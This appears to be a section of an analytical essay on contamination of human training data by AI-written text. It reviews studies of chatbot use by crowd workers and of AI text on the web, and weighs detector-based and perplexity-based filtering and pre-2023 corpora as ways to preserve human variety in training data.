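For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. A detector trained for this task attributed 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries to a language model, depending on the threshold. Because there were only 46 summaries, the true share could have been from about 20 to 60 per cent.

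A month later, the follow-up study *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated a similar rate of language model use, about a third, among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants. In a second test with 720 workers, the estimate was 28 per cent without restrictions. It fell to 16 per cent when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 people given away by other clues, such as impossibly fast work, only 11 admitted it.

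Checking for quality would not have solved the problem. The summaries that the detector attributed to a model were much more alike than the rest, but they also kept more of the essential keywords (40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent), so a developer who kept the best summaries would tend to keep the model's. If a third of the answers come from a model, and model answers pass a quality check twice as often as human ones, half of the answers that pass will be the model's.

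Later estimates vary even more. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk of using AI, but could not confirm who had. They found no use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw obvious signs of a model in up to 45 per cent of submissions, including the statement "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

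*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions instead of using detectors. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable increase in more than three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

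This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots now write most crowd work, at least on Prolific. But it covers only ChatGPT, and three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It also averages over every kind of task. Assistance was more likely in submissions that took longer and paid more, and writing a demonstration probably takes longer and pays more than a typical survey. I therefore expect c to be above 1 per cent for demonstrations, though none of these studies measures it.

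Workers also risk little by using a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. The researchers running those studies approved all 60. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen model-written responses. Six of those 44 kept the responses without treating them differently.

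### The web

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent.

The detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the study counts any page that scores at least 0.2, including pages that people wrote and a model edited. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that the detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, and treats most of these as errors. Similar errors in 2026 would account for about 1 of the 10 percentage points, while missed AI pages would make the true figure higher. The 35 per cent is less certain because only 10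 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

Verdicts on single pages are much less reliable than the totals. A second detector from the same company agreed with the first on 96 per cent of pages, but most pages are human, so the two would often agree by chance. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. This implies that two detectors flagging pages at random would have agreed about 90 per cent of the time. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, the second judged more than a third of the pages flagged by the first to be human.

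Ahrefs, which sells web marketing tools, published a much higher number. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, reports that 74 per cent of 900,000 new English pages contained some AI text, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. His breakdown of the mixed pages implies that about 28 per cent of all the pages were more than 40 per cent AI-written. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to offer to customers, and the article gives no error rate.

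The right definition of human text depends on what the developer wants it for. A page that a person wrote and a model polished can still supply a rare fact, but it is weaker evidence of how people phrase things. Signs of AI are also more common in some sources than others. In 2026, they appeared on around 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages and about 10 per cent of .com pages. A developer could collect text with less AI writing from universities and governments, but it would cover only a narrow range of what people write.

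### Filtering with a detector

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether an imperfect detector is enough to protect models trained repeatedly on their own output when nobody knows which texts are human. They first measured how much damage this training does under different sampling settings by fine-tuning two small models on Wikipedia text, then on the models' own continuations of it for nine rounds, restarting from the pre-trained weights each time.

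Perplexity on human text started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. Human text has a variety score of 89, which measures how little each text repeats its own phrases.

| Sampling method | GPT-2 perplexity, round nine | GPT-2 variety, start to end | SmolLM2 perplexity, round nine | SmolLM2 variety, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 59 | 95 to 100 | 15 | 91 to 92 |
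| Temperature 0.9 | 45 | 88 to 25 | 24 | 83 to 24 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 49 | 92 to 87 | 22 | 87 to 47 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48 | 85 to 70 | 19 | 83 to 57 |
| Beam search | 78 | 17 to 11 | 89 | 7 to 3 |

Even a temperature of 0.9 removed about 70 per cent of the variety. Beam search, which the best-known collapse experiment used, damaged perplexity far more than any of the random methods, so that experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sampling. Plain sampling hardly affected SmolLM2. GPT-2's text became more varied, but its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100.

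For the main test, Drayson and colleagues mixed human and synthetic text and trained a detector to estimate the probability q_i that a model wrote text i. They then drew the training set at random, giving each text the weight

w_i = (1 − q_i)^b / Σ_j (1 − q_j)^b,

where a larger b favours likely human texts more strongly. They drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, with repeats, but used no text more than ten times.

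When humans had written half the pool, training on all of it made the models gradually worse, while resampling prevented the decline. After nine rounds, resampling had lowered perplexity by 26 per cent for GPT-2 with plain sampling, and by 1.5 to 4.5 per cent in the other three tests.

Resampling even beat training on the human texts alone, which Drayson and colleagues take as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the resampled training sets were three times as large as the human-only set, so extra training may explain some of the gain. The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the tests covered fine-tuning, not pre-training.

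The detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of text, but only 86 per cent on new subjects and an unseen model. Suppose a model wrote 35 per cent of a pool and the detector misclassifies 14 per cent of both human and model texts. Discarding everything it flags would reduce the model-written share from 35 to 8 per cent, but also remove 14 per cent of the human text.

The errors of an AI-text detector probably aren't random, which makes it less suitable for filtering human text. It is likely to reject text by people who write in the tidy style of a chatbot. It may also reject unusual human writing, such as dialect, if its training data contained little of it. The human text kept in training would then represent only the people whose writing the detector recognises as human.

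Like a judge, a detector rates one text at a time, so it can miss a distortion in how often different answers appear. A thousand model answers consisting only of "a watch" could each pass as human and still make that answer four times as common as it should be.

### Choosing surprising text

A developer can also choose training text by how well the model already predicts it, regardless of who wrote it. In *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), the model scores every document in a pool of human and accumulated synthetic text at the start of each round. It then trains on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity, meaning those it predicts least well.

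They ran ten rounds with Llama 2 7B and three other models. When Llama trained only on its own continuations of human text, a measure of word variety fell by 7.5 per cent and accuracy on a common-sense test fell by 23 per cent. With the surprise filter, variety stayed close to the level reached with randomly chosen human documents, and accuracy was slightly higher.

The filter worked largely as a detector of human text that needed no labels, since people had written nearly all the documents it chose. People had also written more than half of the pool throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if human text were scarce. In a separate test, more surprising documents did less harm whether they were human or synthetic. Models trained on synthetic documents still collapsed more, so measuring surprise doesn't fully replace knowing where a text came from.

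The filter also rejects predictable human writing. Wikipedia was one of three human sources but supplied fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents chosen in each round. In the retirement example, the twelve human answers that were least predictable to the model would probably be the twelve one-off ideas. If only those were kept, each would make up 8.3 per cent of the data instead of 5, and the watch would disappear. This restores variety, but the frequencies still don't match those in the original human answers.

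Garbled pages and random characters also have high perplexity. Gambetta and colleagues suggest excluding them with an upper limit, which their clean datasets didn't need. On the open web, such a limit could also remove experimental poetry or text in a language that was rare in the model's training data. These are among the kinds of text that developers most need from humans.

### Text from before 2023

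Old text avoids most of these problems. Common Crawl goes back to 2008, and a page in a 2021 crawl must have existed before ChatGPT, whatever date the page carries. The text is also fixed, so new model output can't leak into it. It also predates people's imitation of chatbots. Xu and Malkin cite a study which found that people have started to make more use of words common in model output, such as "delve". A detector can't correct for that, because people really are writing those words.

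But old text doesn't cover new events, products or expressions, and its facts go out of date, as those in stored demonstrations do. Labelling each document with its date might help the model treat old facts as old.

Human answers go out of date faster for some prompts than for others. People's ideas for a retirement present have probably changed little since 2022, but their recommendations for a phone or a programming tool will have changed a lot. Old text is a reasonable source of human answers for the first kind of prompt. For the second, the developer needs recent answers and has to deal with contamination by AI-written text.

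### Whose answers does an anchor contain?

Even uncontaminated text represents only the people who wrote it. Sehgal and colleagues counted about 102,000 active Prolific workers in the United States, 54,000 in the United Kingdom and 13,000 in Canada. The United Kingdom has roughly two and a half times as many per person as the United States. Xu and Malkin recruited only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98 per cent. Such a rule keeps out careless workers, but it may also favour people who give the kind of answer the person paying expects.

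These are pools of research participants, and developers may hire demonstration writers elsewhere. But any small team can lack people who would think of a rare answer, and collecting more answers from the same team won't fix that. Suppose one person in a hundred would ever suggest a beehive. A team of forty writers has a 67 per cent chance of including no such person, whether it writes four hundred demonstrations or forty thousand. The theoretical results assume that each human item is an independent draw from the human distribution. If writers have stable habits, items from the same writer are not independent, so the number of writers matters as well as the number of items.

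Instructions can also make answers more alike. A guideline to suggest practical, affordable presents will rule out some ideas before anyone starts writing. Some evidence suggests that small changes in wording matter. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, directly asking workers not to use language models reduced the share of essential keywords, even in summaries that the detector classed as human. A better test would be to give the same prompts to writers with and without a developer's guidelines and count the ideas in each set of answers.

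A developer also has to decide which people the anchor should represent. Twenty office workers in London would probably suggest different retirement presents from twenty in Lagos. If the anchor contains only the London answers, the model may never suggest what people in Lagos would give, even though people wrote every answer in it.
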